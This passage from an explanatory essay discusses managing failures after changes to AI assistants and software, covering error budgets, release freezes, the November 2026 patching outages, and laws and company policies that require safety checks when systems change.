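The retest should follow every change, including ones that look harmless. Walcer and colleagues describe a caching setting that Google's engineers were fairly sure was safe. The engineers applied it everywhere at once, and YouTube was down for 13 minutes. Abbas and colleagues recommend regression tests (repeats of earlier tests) across updates for general office assistants, whose tasks vary widely and whose models and memories keep changing.

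### A separate budget for the days after a change

A monthly budget lets quiet weeks offset a bad release. To prevent this, an operator could give the first three days after each change a separate budget, with no unused violations carried over from other days. With a limit of two violations per 10,000 conversations, and 20,000 conversations a day, the budget for the three days is 12 violations, and the operator reverses the change if the count reaches 12. The bad release would reach 12 in about 14 hours. A harmless release would average six violations in three days and reach 12 by chance about 2% of the time. With a release every month, that is about one unnecessary reversal every four years.

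Thurgood's example policy has a similar rule. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and act on the root cause, even if the service has met its target. The bad release used half of its assistant's budget, so the rule would apply, provided someone recognised the 60 violations as one incident.

Abbas and colleagues also argue for separate limits by severity. They put a price on failures such as a mistaken refund, but cap the probability of severe ones, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, however well the system performs elsewhere. That would stop an operator from counting leaks against an allowance meant for clumsy replies. However, the cap applies to the probability per request, which is still an average if the operator calculates it over a month, so it would need to apply to each version and to short periods.

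Google Cloud describes a policy for overspent error budgets that escalates in steps. An automatic alert comes first, then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help, and they block releases only if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, prefer a rolling period to calendar months, because under calendar months a team that overspends on day 1 can't release anything for the rest of the month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to delay anything. They also suggest letting product managers override a freeze for a critical feature, but only rarely, and with a formal investigation every time.

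### Fewer changes can mean larger ones

Releasing less often may not prevent failures, even if changes cause them, and a release freeze can create the very cluster it was meant to prevent. Hilton and colleagues explain that when developers keep working during a freeze, their changes pile up. After freezes over Black Friday or New Year, Google expects an unusually high number of failures in the following week, as the delayed changes reach users.

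If each of 20 changes has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault, they contain 0.4 faults on average, whether engineers release them separately or together. But a combined release has a 33% chance of being faulty, and if it fails, engineers have 20 possible causes to check instead of one.

Long gaps between releases also make it harder to know what is still in use. In March 2022, Google removed a database field after engineers had deleted every use of it from the code. But one part of the payments system was on a slow release schedule and still ran the old code. Customers couldn't complete payments, and a Pokémon GO event had to move to another day. Walcer and colleagues conclude that frequent releases, with proper testing, make such surprises less common.

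These experiences come from one company's engineers and include no failure rates for frequent and infrequent releases. They also concern code that a team can divide into small pieces. A deployer can't install a new model in pieces, although it can avoid changing the prompt and the tools on the same day.

Delaying a release can also do harm, because the current version may have known flaws. If a new version would prevent two violations a day, holding it back for a week allows 14 violations. If it has a 10% chance of being as bad as the release that caused 60 violations, waiting prevents at most six on average. The operator should release it sooner, perhaps with closer monitoring. If the new version only changes the assistant's tone, the same wait is probably worthwhile.

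### The outages of November 2026

Delaying a security fix leaves more time for an attack. A string of outages in November 2026 raised the opposite concern, that patching itself causes failures. None of the outages was a failure of an AI system's behaviour, but AI played an indirect part, because AI tools were finding software flaws faster than before and organisations were rushing to fix them.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) give the following causes.

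| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 November (reports differ) | a flaw in a network fix from the summer, plus a newer bug |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | a router problem |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | a software bug affecting internal hardware |
| United Airlines | 16 November | none given |
| Apple | 17 November | an internal update |
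| Marriott | 17 November | an unspecified technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | patches to the programming language PHP |

The NSA outage is the only one that a named official blamed on security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause. The NSA said only that the problem arose "during scheduled routine maintenance".

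Even here, the cause may be less simple, because one person told Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, that the network had been unstable for weeks. It's also unclear how hurried the patching was, since the agency had scheduled the work and the outage came at least 17 days after the October alert about PHP.

According to Deutscher, Clayton linked the other outages to larger-scale patching too. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote him only on the NSA's outage, and they report that the government and most of the companies involved saw no evidence of a common cause. The table supports at most a modest version of Clayton's claim. Apple's outage followed an update, and Microsoft's partly did, but nobody has said that either update fixed a security flaw found by AI. The reports also don't count the organisations that installed the PHP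 patches without trouble, and measuring the risk of patching would require that number.

Waiting would also have been unsafe, because attackers now use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite. The longer an operator delays, the better known the unpatched flaw becomes. Thurgood's policy sensibly exempts security fixes from a freeze, but that doesn't mean they should skip a staged rollout. An operator can patch a few machines, check that they restart, and patch the rest the same day. Such a short check won't catch every bug, since one of the two in Microsoft's case went undetected for three months.

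### Laws and company policies on changes

A few laws tie checks to changes. Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the maker of a medical device agree a change control plan with the FDA in advance. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan for a device with AI should describe the planned changes and the methods for testing and introducing them, and assess their risks. Changes within the plan need no new application, but other changes generally need one if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

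Article 43 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

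California's law on the most advanced models, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Some developers also have voluntary rules for when changes call for a new safety assessment, which they can rewrite at any time. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they make the earlier safety assessment out of date. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements, though Anthropic has since revised the policy.

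Most of these triggers concern large or planned changes. An overnight edit to a chatbot's system prompt, like the one that set off Grok's failures in May 2025, probably wouldn't activate any of them. The triggers also mainly require checks before a change, and none requires the company to publish its failure rate in the days afterward.
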